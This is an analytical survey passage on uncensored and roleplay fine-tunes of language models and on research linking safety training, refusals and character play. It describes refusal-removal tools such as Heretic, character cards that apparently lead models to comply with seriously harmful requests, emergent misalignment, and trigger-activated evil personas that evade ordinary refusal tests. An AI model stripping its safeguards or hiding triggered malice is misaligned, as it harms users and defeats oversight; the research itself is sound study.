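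Quantized copies of uncensored models behaved much like the originals, which helps with the question the MMLU scores left open. But most of the parent models in that row already rarely refused, so the result doesn't show that a model that does refuse would keep refusing at 4 bits.

The phrase search seems to have missed a lot of compliance. Across all the uncensored models, 69% of replies had no refusal phrase and the average harm rating was 4.24. If the other 31% had been real refusals with a rating of 1, the average could not have been above 3.77, even if every remaining reply had received a 5. So, assuming that GPT-4o rated all the replies, the search must have counted many harmful answers as refusals. Its list includes phrases like "harmful to human beings", which can appear in a compliant answer. The effect of training and editing may therefore be larger than the table shows.

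Erotic roleplay was one of the most common purposes. Lin and colleagues found keywords for it in the descriptions or tags of 3,446 of the models. But they sampled models by production method rather than purpose, so the refusal results don't separate roleplay models from hacking assistants.

### Merges

Some makers merge models to combine good roleplay with few refusals. The page for *L3 Evil Stheno v3.2 8B* describes it as a blend of the best roleplay model and the best uncensored one. The maker's only comment on the results is that they are "quite good and verbose".

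Lin and colleagues have the most detailed example of how refusals combine. Konstanta-7B is a merge of two models, one of which has "Evil" in its name:

| Model | Replies without a refusal phrase | Harm rating by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a | 85% | 4.69 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B-v2 | 47% | 3.83 |
| Konstanta-7B, the merge | 58% | 4.65 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that merges balance the behaviour of their parents. The 58% fits that conclusion and is closer to the milder parent's figure, but the harm rating is almost the same as the evil parent's. The rating is probably the better guide because the phrase search worked so poorly. With 55 requests, the difference between 47% and 58% is also only six replies.

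A more serious limitation is that neither parent was safe. The same is true of most of the merge sample, since the parents answered 62% of the requests on average. Makers do combine safe models with unsafe ones, and Lin and colleagues mention a merge of Meta's official Llama 2 chat model with an erotic model called MLewd. But an average over merges whose parents were already mostly compliant can't show how much of the official model's caution remains after such a merge.

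Some evidence suggests that blending can also add refusals. Han and Takahashi tested RESTA, an earlier method that adds a "safety vector" to a model's parameters. The vector is the difference between the parameters of the official assistant and those of a deliberately unsafe copy of it. They added half of this vector to each of the small Llama models. The average safety score rose by 5.9 points, the score for answering harmless requests rose by 1.6, and general ability fell by 0.5. These numbers are uncertain because the judges disagreed. If the effect is real, though, a hobbyist who blends a roleplay model with an official assistant to make it more intelligent might also bring back some of the assistant's refusals. Testing this would take little extra work, because makers of roleplay merges already produce dozens of candidates and would only need to count the refusals in each.

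### Refusal counts for four roleplay models

The comparison below uses refusal counts from model pages and covers four roleplay fine-tunes for which someone published a count for the version that the maker released. Ideally, we would instead compare the most downloaded roleplay fine-tune of each major parent with that parent, using willingness and writing scores from the data file that DontPlanToEnd posts for the UGI Leaderboard.

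Comparing two UGI scores can still mislead. In *Added to the UGI leaderboard*, async0x42 reported that a remake of the roleplay model Magnum v1 on a newer parent, Qwen2.5, had a slightly higher UGI score than the original but a lower rating for writing style. The maker attributed the higher score to Qwen2.5's greater knowledge, so the score is not evidence that the remake refused less.

The refusal counts come from Heretic, a program that automates the removal of refusals. It counts how many of 100 test prompts a model refuses before and after the change, and its users often post both numbers. The "before" number measures refusals in the roleplay model as released.

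*Cydonia-24B-v4.3-heretic-v2*, a page on the model-hosting service Featherless, reports 73 refusals for the original Cydonia 24B v4.3. Featherless dates the altered copy, heretic-v2, to 20 December 2025. Another user altered the same model separately and counted 74 refusals, according to *Cydonia 24B v4.3 absolute heresy*. *Magidonia 24B v4.3 absolute heresy* reports 73 for Magidonia, which has the same size and version number as Cydonia. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-8B-Stheno-v3.4-Heretic* reports that Stheno v3.4, a roleplay model by Sao10K, refused all 100 prompts. A copy of a model page on FriendliAI, another hosting service, lists 13 refusals for Nymphaea-RP.

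| Roleplay fine-tune | Parent | Refusals out of 100 | 95% Wilson interval | Largest possible fall from the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cydonia 24B v4.3 | A Mistral model, judging by its chat template | 73 and 74 | 64 to 81% (for 73) | 27 points |
| Magidonia 24B v4.3 | Probably a Mistral model | 73 | 64 to 81% | 27 points |
| Stheno v3.4 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 96 to 100% | 0 |
| Nymphaea-RP 14B | Ministral 3 14B Instruct, after removal of its refusals | 13 | 8 to 21% | Not meaningful |

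The last column gives the lowest possible value of ΔR, the change in refusal rate from parent to fine-tune. We can't calculate ΔR itself without the parents' counts, but no parent can refuse more than all 100 prompts, so ΔR can't be lower than the fine-tune's rate minus 100%. Stheno refused all 100 prompts, so it can't have refused fewer of them than its parent. Cydonia's refusal rate can be at most 27 points below its parent's, and it may not have fallen at all.

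*DreamFast-qwen3-8b-heretic*, by CCSSNE, reports 100 refusals for the official Qwen3 8B on this kind of test. If Cydonia's parent were equally strict, Cydonia would have lost about a quarter of its refusals, close to Zhao and colleagues' average. But the parent may well be less strict, since the early Mistral assistant in Xie and colleagues' tests fulfilled most requests. Cydonia could even refuse more than its parent.

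It isn't clear where Stheno's refusals came from. In *Llama-3.1-8B-Stheno-v3.4*, Sao10K comments that tuning on "L3.1 base" did not give good results, but "base" could mean the pretrained base model or just Llama 3.1 as a starting point. If Stheno descends from the assistant version, roleplay training left that version's refusals intact. If it descends from the base model, the refusals must have come largely from the fine-tuning data, as they did in PygmalionAI's Metharme.

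Comparing Nymphaea with the wrong parent could easily mislead. It refuses very little, and its page names Ministral 3 14B Instruct as the starting point. But the maker used Heretic on that model before any roleplay training, and says this is why the fine-tune is "quite uncensored". Someone who compared Nymphaea with Mistral's official release would probably find a huge drop in refusals and might blame the roleplay data. The 13 remaining refusals might be ones that Heretic missed, or the roleplay training might have brought some back.

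All of these counts have the weaknesses of a phrase search. amarck, in *Qwen3.8-27B-Heretic*, describes the same measure as refusal-keyword matches on Heretic's default prompts. The near-identical counts of 73 and 74 show that different people can reproduce a count, but not that it is accurate. People also have more reason to run Heretic on a roleplay model that refuses a lot, so these four models are a skewed sample and we can't infer from them what is typical.

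They do show that a roleplay model can have a good reputation among hobbyists and still refuse often. TheDrummer's page for Cydonia 24B v4.3 quotes users who praise its prose, plot twists and distinct characters. These quotes don't give us a roleplay score to compare with the 73. Still, if good acting required a model to give up its refusals, we wouldn't expect hobbyists to like this one so much.

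### What the makers were trying to do

Some makers care much more about refusals than others. In *Cydonia 24B v4.2.0*, TheDrummer argues that limiting a model to a positive outlook also limits what it can imagine, and presents fine-tuning as a way to broaden its language. On this view, refusals are one symptom of a wider blandness. BeaverAI, the community that TheDrummer's pages invite users to join, advertises a test version as "Less censored, less positive", as if the two belonged together.

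Other makers seem content with some refusals. The page for *Impish Magic 24B*, a model intended for roleplay and adventure stories, rates it 6.5 out of 10, where 10 is completely uncensored. The description of *M3.2-24B-Loki-V1.3* by Steelskull, Tarek07 and Darkhn instead emphasizes its dataset of 370 million tokens, selected for high-quality roleplay and knowledge of established fictional worlds. If a model like Loki refuses less than its parent, that could be an unintended side effect of training on those stories.

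Some developers favor fewer refusals when they choose between versions of a model. Soulkyn (2026) runs a leaderboard for its roleplay fine-tuning experiments, in which "freedom" makes up 10% of the score, coding 5%, and creativity, which includes how consistently a model plays its character, 15%. Soulkyn defines freedom as the absence of both bias and censorship, so a version can gain points by refusing less. A developer who selects models by this score will tend to release ones that refuse less, even without trying to remove refusals from any particular model.

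These pages show what the makers aimed for, but they aren't evidence of results. The makers write "less censored" without specifying how much less, compared with what, or on which requests. Impish Magic's 6.5 is its maker's own rating and isn't comparable with a W/10 of 6.5. No released roleplay fine-tune discussed here has a measured fall in refusals from its unaltered parent. The measured falls are in models that researchers trained themselves, in coding models and other tools, and in models that someone uncensored on purpose.

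Users' reports suggest that refusals may also depend on whether the model has a character to play. In one discussion on Hugging Face, a user complained that a Llama 3 roleplay model was still highly censored, even though its maker had trained it partly on data meant to reduce refusals. When the user gave it single plain prompts, it sometimes declined to write an erotic poem or a joke about a politician. The maker replied that it was primarily a roleplay model and suggested adding a character description. Another user had given the model a character card for an assistant and said it then refused no requests, including several that most people would consider seriously harmful.

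A tester quoted on TheDrummer's page for Cydonia 24B v3 similarly reported minimal refusals, which happened "in assistant contexts" when a request was extreme. This could also explain why a tester of version 4.3 met no refusals while Heretic's users counted 73 or 74. People who test a roleplay model mostly play scenes with it, and few work through a list of a hundred harmful requests.

The roleplay training may not have caused this difference. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an ordinary Mistral assistant fulfilled nearly all the requests when they were reworded as role play. A roleplay model that stops refusing once it has a character card might therefore be doing just what its parent model would do. Testing this would require giving the parent the same card and requests, and none of the users in these discussions reported trying that.

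## Does safety training make models worse at playing characters?

If acting and refusing compete, safety training should make a model a worse actor. Villains are the obvious test, since a convincing villain lies, schemes and hurts people. Current models do play villains less faithfully than heroes, and in one model family the gap widened sharply after training on which answers people prefer. But nobody has shown that learning to refuse is the cause.

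### Moral RolePlay

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Moral RolePlay, a test built from scenes in novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four levels, from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains who set out to harm others, such as Joffrey Baratheon. Villains made up only 2.6% of the full collection, so the researchers drew a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level. Each model received a character's profile, a scene, and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor.

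A language model then judged how well the result fitted the character's listed traits. It gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5, and the character's score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D<sub>m</sub> + 0.15T,

where D is the total severity, D<sub>m</sub> is the severity of the worst flaw, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. Suppose a scheming queen speaks six times. The judge finds that she gives away a secret (severity 3) and loses her temper (severity 2). Then D is 5, D<sub>m</sub> is 3 and T is 6, so she scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

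The table shows the averages for all 18 models, counting reasoning and non-reasoning versions separately, and the scores of three of them:

| Character level | All models | GLM-4.6 | Claude Opus 4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 3.41 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.34 | 3.08 | 3.09 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.96 | 2.48 | 2.41 |

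Models score an average of 0.59 lower when playing villains than when playing paragons. The largest drop, 0.43, comes where characters become self-serving. An extra flaw of severity 1 lowers a score by at least 0.5, so the average gap is equivalent to roughly one more minor slip per character. GLM-4.6, by the Chinese developer Zhipu, ranked first for villains, with 2.96, but only tenth on Arena, a general chat leaderboard.

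Yi and colleagues checked whether the pattern depended on how they ran the models. Telling a model that it was the character, rather than that it was playing the role, made almost no difference (villains scored 2.61 and 2.60). Turning on step-by-step reasoning in seven models that offer it didn't help either (the villains' average went from 2.59 to 2.57).

### Scheming and shouting

Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the penalty was 3.54 for deceitful characters, 3.39 for manipulative ones and 3.33 for cruel ones. Yi and colleagues argue that models fail at portraying these traits because safety training teaches them to be honest and helpful.

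Yi and colleagues' main example is a scene between Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, and Erawan, a suspicious king whose tower she wants to enter. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits and lost 8 points for inconsistencies. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning turned on, had the two characters shout insults and threaten each other, and lost 16. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage deceptive language more than plain aggression.

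That could be true, but it would be odd for an overly gentle model to write physical threats. Deception may be harder to write because the model has to track what each character knows and is hiding. If that were the whole explanation, though, we might expect reasoning to have helped.

The trait scores fit the safety explanation less well than the averages suggest. Loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists (3.42), and there is no obvious reason why safety training would make a model worse at playing loyalty. The penalty also seems to depend heavily on the particular character or scene. The profiles of Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* describe both as malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89.

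### Is safety training the cause?

Moral RolePlay can't show whether safety training makes models worse at playing characters, because Yi and colleagues didn't compare any model with a version of itself that had no safety training. The limitations section of the 2026 version discusses literary genre, language and prompts, but not this missing comparison.

The four Claude entries ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 models at playing villains despite high Arena scores, and Yi and colleagues attribute this to Claude's strong safety alignment. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked below every Claude entry, and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop in score from paragons to villains, at 0.85. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often any of the models refuse, and we would need those rates for all 18 to use this ranking as evidence about safety training.

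The safety explanation also doesn't easily account for the small difference between egoists and villains. A model trained to avoid harm should presumably have much more trouble playing someone who enjoys hurting people than someone who is merely selfish. But the average score fell by only 0.09, and four models (GLM-4.6, Kimi K2, o3 and Qwen3-Max) did slightly better as villains. Perhaps safety training discourages selfishness and deceit about as much as cruelty, but the test doesn't show whether it does.

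Villains might be harder to play regardless of a model's training, or judges might grade them more strictly. The scoring formula could also contribute, because each turn adds 0.15 to the score. If villains tended to have four fewer turns than heroes, they would score 0.6 lower for the same flaws, which is about the size of the whole gap.

### One model before and after preference training

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had each model play three characters from the same story for 18 turns. GPT-4o judged the results. All five open-weight models they tested scored between 5.9 and 9.2 points lower in scenes where at least two of the three characters were immoral.

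For one of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, they also tested copies from three stages of training. The first copy had learned to follow instructions from examples. The second had then been trained towards preferred answers using DPO (direct preference optimization). The last had also been trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding.

| OLMo 3.1 32B | Fidelity, moral scenes | Fidelity, immoral scenes | Overall, moral scenes | Overall, immoral scenes |
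|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.9 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| After DPO | 16.7 | 7.0 | 25.4 | 17.8 |
| After the last stage | 15.2 | 7.6 | 26.8 | 20.3 |

DPO cut fidelity in immoral scenes by almost half and slightly raised it in moral ones. Before DPO, the difference between the two kinds of scene was small and not statistically significant. This is much better evidence than a ranking of unrelated models. The characters and the judge stayed the same, so neither the difficulty of playing villains nor a strict judge can easily explain why the gap grew.

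But the overall score for immoral scenes went up. That score also covers how human the characters seem and how good the storyline is, and the storyline score rose from 26.7 to 40.0. So the training made the model write better storylines but less faithful villains. Whether that makes it worse at roleplay depends on which of these matters more to the user.

DPO rewards whatever the preferred answers have in common, which can include a pleasant tone, clear structure and good advice as well as refusals. Jun and colleagues didn't train a copy on refusals alone, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. They also tested the training stages of only one model family.

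### Are villains just harder?

Jun and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a character's morals by rewriting profiles to reverse characters' morality while keeping their names and other basic facts. For Qwen3-235B, making moral characters immoral lowered the score by 22.2 points, while making immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5.

This result may be lopsided because rewriting a profile in either direction damages it, for example by leaving a famous hero's name on a murderer. If the damage and the effect of morality add together, the effect of morality is (22.2 + 3.5)/2, or about 13 points, and the damage is (22.2 − 3.5)/2, or about 9. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives about 11 and 9. Immorality therefore seems to lower the score considerably even when the basic character stays the same, though this alone doesn't show whether training is responsible.

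Jun and colleagues also asked people to rate some of the scenes from 1 to 5 and told them not to reward or penalize a character's moral attitudes. The raters still scored immoral characters lower, at 2.69 versus 3.19 for a Qwen3 model and 3.39 versus 3.63 for Mistral Small. Only one person rated each sample, but the ratings make it less likely that the whole gap comes from a bias against villains in GPT-4o's scoring.

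The researchers then found a way to improve the villains without any training. For each token, the model calculates its preferences twice, once with the full profile and once with a copy that leaves out the immoral parts. The method adds the difference to the original preferences:

z<sub>new</sub> = z<sub>full</sub> + α(z<sub>full</sub> − z<sub>clean</sub>).

With α = 1, the value used in the experiments, a threatening word that scores 2 with the full profile and 1 with the clean one gets a final score of 3. The method raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity in immoral scenes from 6.4 to 14.4, slightly above its score in moral scenes, and raised Mistral Small's from 15.8 to 24.4.

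Since the parameters didn't change, these models must already have been able to play villains better than they normally do. Suppression by training explains this better than a lack of skill does, although exaggerating a villain's traits may also make those traits easier for a judge to spot.

Playing villains more faithfully also didn't lead the models to produce much unsafe text. Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.7% of Qwen3-8B's lines in immoral scenes, up from 0.3%. But these were conversations between characters, with no user asking for a working poison recipe, so the test is weak evidence about whether the models would still refuse to give one.

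### A kind manner without refusals

A model can soften a character without refusing anything. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to social survey questions with those of real people. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 gave kinder or more socially approved answers than the base versions at four of five sizes. The average bias across the study's 18 models was small, but it was largest on avoiding harm and making a good impression.

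Li and colleagues then had three models answer as malicious people. The answers never became less benevolent than the human sample's on helping others, avoiding harm or making a good impression. The difficulty of writing villains doesn't easily explain this, because choosing a survey answer takes no skill with plot or dialogue. However, all three models had been through assistant training, and Li and colleagues didn't give the malicious descriptions to base models.

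Makers of roleplay models have a similar complaint about what they call positivity bias. TheDrummer compares a model with this bias to an innocent person who can't imagine murder and gets confused when forced to deal with it. SicariusSicariiStuff made *Negative LLAMA 70B* to reduce this bias in Llama 3.3 70B, and says other language models have it too. In the maker's examples, a character's legs hurt after a long journey, and a character may hit a user who makes them angry enough.

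Neither example involves a request that a model would need to refuse. SicariusSicariiStuff says the model isn't focused on "unalignment", though it is "pretty uncensored". If that description is accurate, a maker can work on a model's cheerfulness without mainly targeting its refusals, and a developer might be able to train a model to refuse dangerous requests without making every character it plays friendly.

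### What community models could add

The villain leaderboard includes no community fine-tunes, and nobody seems to have published a Moral RolePlay score for one. Jun and colleagues cite the benchmark, but they used their own characters and tested only developers' models. Running the existing test on a few released fine-tunes and the models they were trained from would help a lot in answering whether safety training makes models worse at playing characters.

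The most useful comparison would be between an official assistant and a copy that someone has edited with Heretic, which removes refusals without giving the model any practice at acting. If V is the average villain score and P is the average paragon score, the effect specific to villains is

(V<sub>edited</sub> − V<sub>parent</sub>) − (P<sub>edited</sub> − P<sub>parent</sub>).

Suppose the parent scores 2.6 on villains and 3.2 on paragons, while the edited copy scores 2.9 and 3.1. The effect is the villain change minus the paragon change, or 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, which would suggest that whatever makes the model refuse also makes it worse at playing villains. If the effect were near zero for several edited models but clearly positive for Negative LLAMA, a pleasant manner would be the more likely cause. Researchers should report the two changes separately, because the effect would also be positive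 if an edit lowered the paragon score and left the villain score unchanged.

Villain-tuned models are easier to find, but their results are harder to interpret. Featherless describes *Fallen Gemma3 12B v1* (2025), another of TheDrummer's models, as an "evil tune" of Gemma 3 12B. If it played villains better than the original Gemma, the reason could be weaker safety training or added training on villainous material. The two tend to change together. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more villain dialogue in a model's training data raised its roleplay scores and lowered its safety scores. Adding a Heretic-edited copy of Gemma 3 12B to the comparison would show the effect of removing refusals without the villain training.

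## When does a stable character make a model safer?

If staying in character and refusing harmful requests support each other, models with steadier characters should refuse more. Some evidence suggests a link, since training that turns a model malicious also tends to make the characters it plays less repeatable. But harmless training causes much of the same instability, and some malicious models have very steady characters.

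### Susceptibility and robustness

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models a standard questionnaire about moral values. Each model answered the 30 questions, on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants.

Robustness is how repeatable the answers are within one character. If σ<sub>pq</sub> is the standard deviation of character p's ten answers to question q, and σ̄ is the average of these over all characters and questions, then

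R = 1/σ̄.

Suppose the tour guide answers 4 nine times and 5 once. The standard deviation is 0.32, and a model whose answers varied this much on every question would have a robustness of about 3.2. Robustness measures repeatability rather than fidelity.

Susceptibility, S, measures how much a model's answers vary between characters. For each question, Costa and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the characters' average answers, then take the mean over all questions. If half the characters average 2 on a question and half average 3, the standard deviation for that question is 0.5. A model that answered as the same polite assistant every time would have a susceptibility of zero, but its robustness could still be perfect.

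The models varied widely in robustness. DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast scored about 3.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108. A model would score 108 if its ten answers were identical in every set except one in 34, where a single answer was off by a point. Model family explained about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and size had no clear effect. Susceptibility varied much less, with the highest score only 1.6 times the lowest, and was almost uncorrelated with robustness (−0.03).

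Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be an assistant. That's plausible, but models in a family usually share much of their earlier training too, and the study didn't compare any model with its base version.

The study didn't test harmful requests, so it provides no evidence that Claude models are robust for the same reason that they are cautious. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness in their answers. At a temperature of zero, every model would be perfectly robust. The score therefore mainly reflects how strongly a model prefers one number to the next, even if the answer it prefers is terrible.

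### Persona-model collapse

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of harmful material makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the experiment that gave it its name, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. One explanation is that the model treats the insecure code as a sign that it is now playing a darker character.

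Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that the training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and keep each one steady, which they call persona-model collapse. To test this, they trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and trained separate copies on secure code as a control. They then repeated the questionnaire with the same 100 characters.

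| Measure | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score out of 100, average of four models | 92 | 89 | 56 |
| Average change in robustness | | −60% | −75% |
| GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |

Most of the robustness loss also occurred after harmless training, though the share depends on the measure. Robustness is the reciprocal of how much a character's answers vary, so a 60% fall means that they vary 2.5 times as much as before, and a 75% fall means that they vary 4 times as much. Measured by variation, secure code produced about half of the increase. Low robustness is a poor warning sign by either measure. When Costa and Vicente repeated the test on GPT-4o with a personality questionnaire, the copy trained on secure code lost 57% of its robustness, although its alignment score rose slightly, from 93 to 96.

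Susceptibility distinguishes the two kinds of training better. It rose by 70% on average after training on insecure code. On the personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code and by 1% after training on secure code.

The answers had moved to the ends of the scale, which raises susceptibility because the characters differ more from one another. That rise could be mistaken for better acting. If two characters who used to answer 2 and 3 now answer 0 and 5, that question's contribution to susceptibility goes from 0.5 to 2.5, even though both characters have become caricatures.

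The inconsistencies were also larger after training on insecure code. When a character's answers to a question varied, they often differed by two points or more, whereas after training on secure code most differed by only one. In the copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code, the same character's ten answers to one question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, which means the character firmly agreed one time and firmly disagreed another. This happened twice in the copy trained on secure code and never in the original model.

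Some evidence suggests that the insecure copies aren't simply broken. Their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge exam, didn't fall by a detectable amount, and GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table without a mistake in 300 tries. The Qwen results are more worrying. On a 100-point scale for coherence in ordinary conversation, the older model fell from 99 to 46 after training on secure code and to 51 after training on insecure code, so both copies were badly damaged.

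Costa and Vicente left out a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because its fine-tuned copies answered most ordinary questions with code. In an earlier abstract, they included DeepSeek instead of the newer Qwen and reported that susceptibility rose by 55% on average and robustness fell by 65%. With only four models, replacing one changes the averages a good deal.

Other harmful data had weaker effects. The researchers trained two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports, using less aggressive training settings. Susceptibility rose by 4 to 16%, and several of the increases were small compared with their margins of error. Robustness fell by 38 to 47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice.

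They also looked at the internal states of the older Qwen model as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. At the last layer, the states of the model trained on insecure code varied along about 10% fewer independent directions than those of the copy trained on secure code. This fits the idea that the model trained on insecure code distinguishes characters less finely, but the difference was tiny in most other layers, and there was only one training run of each kind.

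None of these models was a community roleplay fine-tune, and Costa and Vicente didn't measure refusals. Their alignment score is GPT-4o's rating of answers to eight open-ended questions. The experiment shows that harmful training makes characters less stable, but it doesn't test whether stabilising the characters would make the model safe. To test this, Costa and Vicente suggest training a model on harmful data while also rewarding it for answering the questionnaires as it did before. If the model still turned malicious, stable characters would not have protected it.

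### Malicious and steady

Other experiments suggest that a model can be both malicious and consistent. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama and a Qwen model on answers written in the voice of an openly evil assistant, and trained other copies on advice that was merely wrong. The evil assistants were more misaligned, and more consistently so, including on subjects that weren't in their training data. They kept their general knowledge, while the copies trained on wrong advice lost some. Part of the gap in misalignment may come from the scoring, since the judge counted only clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so bad advice without malice scored close to zero.

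Su and colleagues also trained models to switch to the bad character only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the models still refused nearly all harmful requests, so they would have scored well on a normal refusal test.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares stability more directly, between emergently misaligned models and models trained to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same number of examples for each. The misaligned models were more likely to defend their claims when challenged and were more consistent in new situations. A model that resists correction in this way is persistent, but it is not safe.

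These results don't necessarily conflict with persona-model collapse. Costa and Vicente asked their models to play 100 assigned characters, whereas Su and colleagues mostly looked at how the assistant behaved by default. Training could make the default assistant consistently malicious while making the model worse at playing other characters, in which case misaligned models would be less coherent in roleplay but not in their ordinary answers.

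### Refusals return as the character fades

Few studies measure fidelity and refusal in the same conversations. *Persistent Personas?* is the best available. Seven models played eight characters from RoleBench, including Gaston, Queen Catherine and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of over 100 rounds. The user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten different lengths and then asked XSTest's safe and unsafe questions.

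At the start of a conversation, models with a character complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, and refused more harmless requests. As the conversations went on, they stayed in character less well and refused more harmful requests, approaching the rate of the models without a character. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, engaged with a question about killing someone painfully when the user opened with it, but flatly refused after 102 rounds of interview.

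The models were safest when they had partly stopped playing the character, which is the opposite of what we would expect if staying in character supported refusal. The researchers also found that 41% of the word patterns that had distinguished a character's replies from the model's usual ones had disappeared by the end, so the models seem to have drifted back to their default behaviour.

However, the result depends on who the characters were. Drifting away from Gaston makes the model safer if the default assistant refuses more than Gaston would, but drifting away from a very scrupulous nurse might make it less safe. Conversation length and fidelity to the character also changed together, so we can't tell how much of the rise in refusals came from length alone.

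Some of the early compliance was also harmless. Gemma 3 4B was playing Michael Scott, the hapless manager in *The Office*, when a user asked it how to snipe a local politician. It replied that this was really about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people. Under the study's definition that isn't a refusal, but the reply wouldn't help anyone carry out a shooting.

Over-refusal kept rising in the interviews but not in the conversations about practical tasks. Some of these refusals suited the character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, replied that it wasn't some Disney character's personal assistant and wouldn't hand out people's addresses anyway. Other refusals would ruin a story. Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first gave atmospheric advice about staging a massacre for a television programme, but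 after 102 rounds it refused to discuss it "even for a fictional TV show".

The study presented each dangerous question once, after a long chat about something else. It didn't test the most interesting case, a user who keeps pushing for the same dangerous thing.

### A safety monitor and two opposite personalities

A character whose job is to refuse can raise a model's refusal rate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas, including a "Safety Monitor". That persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%, or from 42 to 56 of the 79 prompts. The sentence "You are a safety monitor" alone produced half of the gain.

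The example that Hu and colleagues give comes from Qwen2.5 7B. Their fuller results, which use each model's default prompt as the baseline, show how far the effect extends to other models:

| Refusal rate on JailbreakBench | Default prompt | Average of 12 personas | Safety persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.7% | 53.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 17.7% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.4% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
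| Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Having a persona made little difference on average, so Qwen and Llama must have responded to the instructions in the safety persona. Its full description includes looking for dangerous content and keeping "firm boundaries", which is close to an instruction to refuse. We therefore learn that these two models follow such instructions, but little about whether playing a character well makes a model safer. The main results also don't include a refusal rate for harmless requests.

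According to Hu and colleagues, the models in the last row lost their safety training when their makers trained them on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and no persona then made them refuse. A persona seems able to strengthen refusals that a model has already learned but not to create them. If this also holds for uncensored models used for roleplay, giving one the character card of a scrupulous nurse may change its tone without making it refuse harmful requests.

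*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) found that giving a model a persona made it refuse less often, and that the character's values had little to do with the effect. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to divide points between two arbitrary groups, a task psychologists use to show that people favour their own group even when membership means nothing. In one version of the task, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% as someone warm and cooperative, and 1.9% as someone sceptical and comfortable with disagreement. Both personas also refused less than the plain model in the three other versions.

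If a character's content decided whether refusals rise or fall, we might expect opposite personalities to have different effects. But dividing points is harmless, so the fall Bose measured was in over-refusal, and the personas might not have had the same effect on requests for a poison. It is also unclear whether just any persona would have reduced over-refusal, because Bose didn't test one that consisted only of a name.

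Bose nearly missed the effect because the program that detected refusals searched for phrases with straight apostrophes. The model wrote curly ones, so the program at first classified the refusals as unreadable answers.

Bose's result also conflicts with *Persistent Personas?*, in which characters refused more harmless requests than the plain models did. One possible reason is that a fictional character such as Juno has opinions about what to answer, while a one-sentence personality mainly gives the model permission to take part. The two studies used different models and requests, so this is only a guess.

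### Open Character Training

Prompted characters fade, so testing models with a character trained into their parameters would be more informative. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) made 33 such models by training each of 11 personalities into each of three small assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personalities include a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing, and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

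For each personality, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to find some levity in serious subjects. A larger model then answered various prompts in that character. The researchers used DPO, the same kind of preference training that weakened OLMo's villains, to train the small model to prefer those answers to its own. Finally, the small model wrote reflections on its personality and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts.

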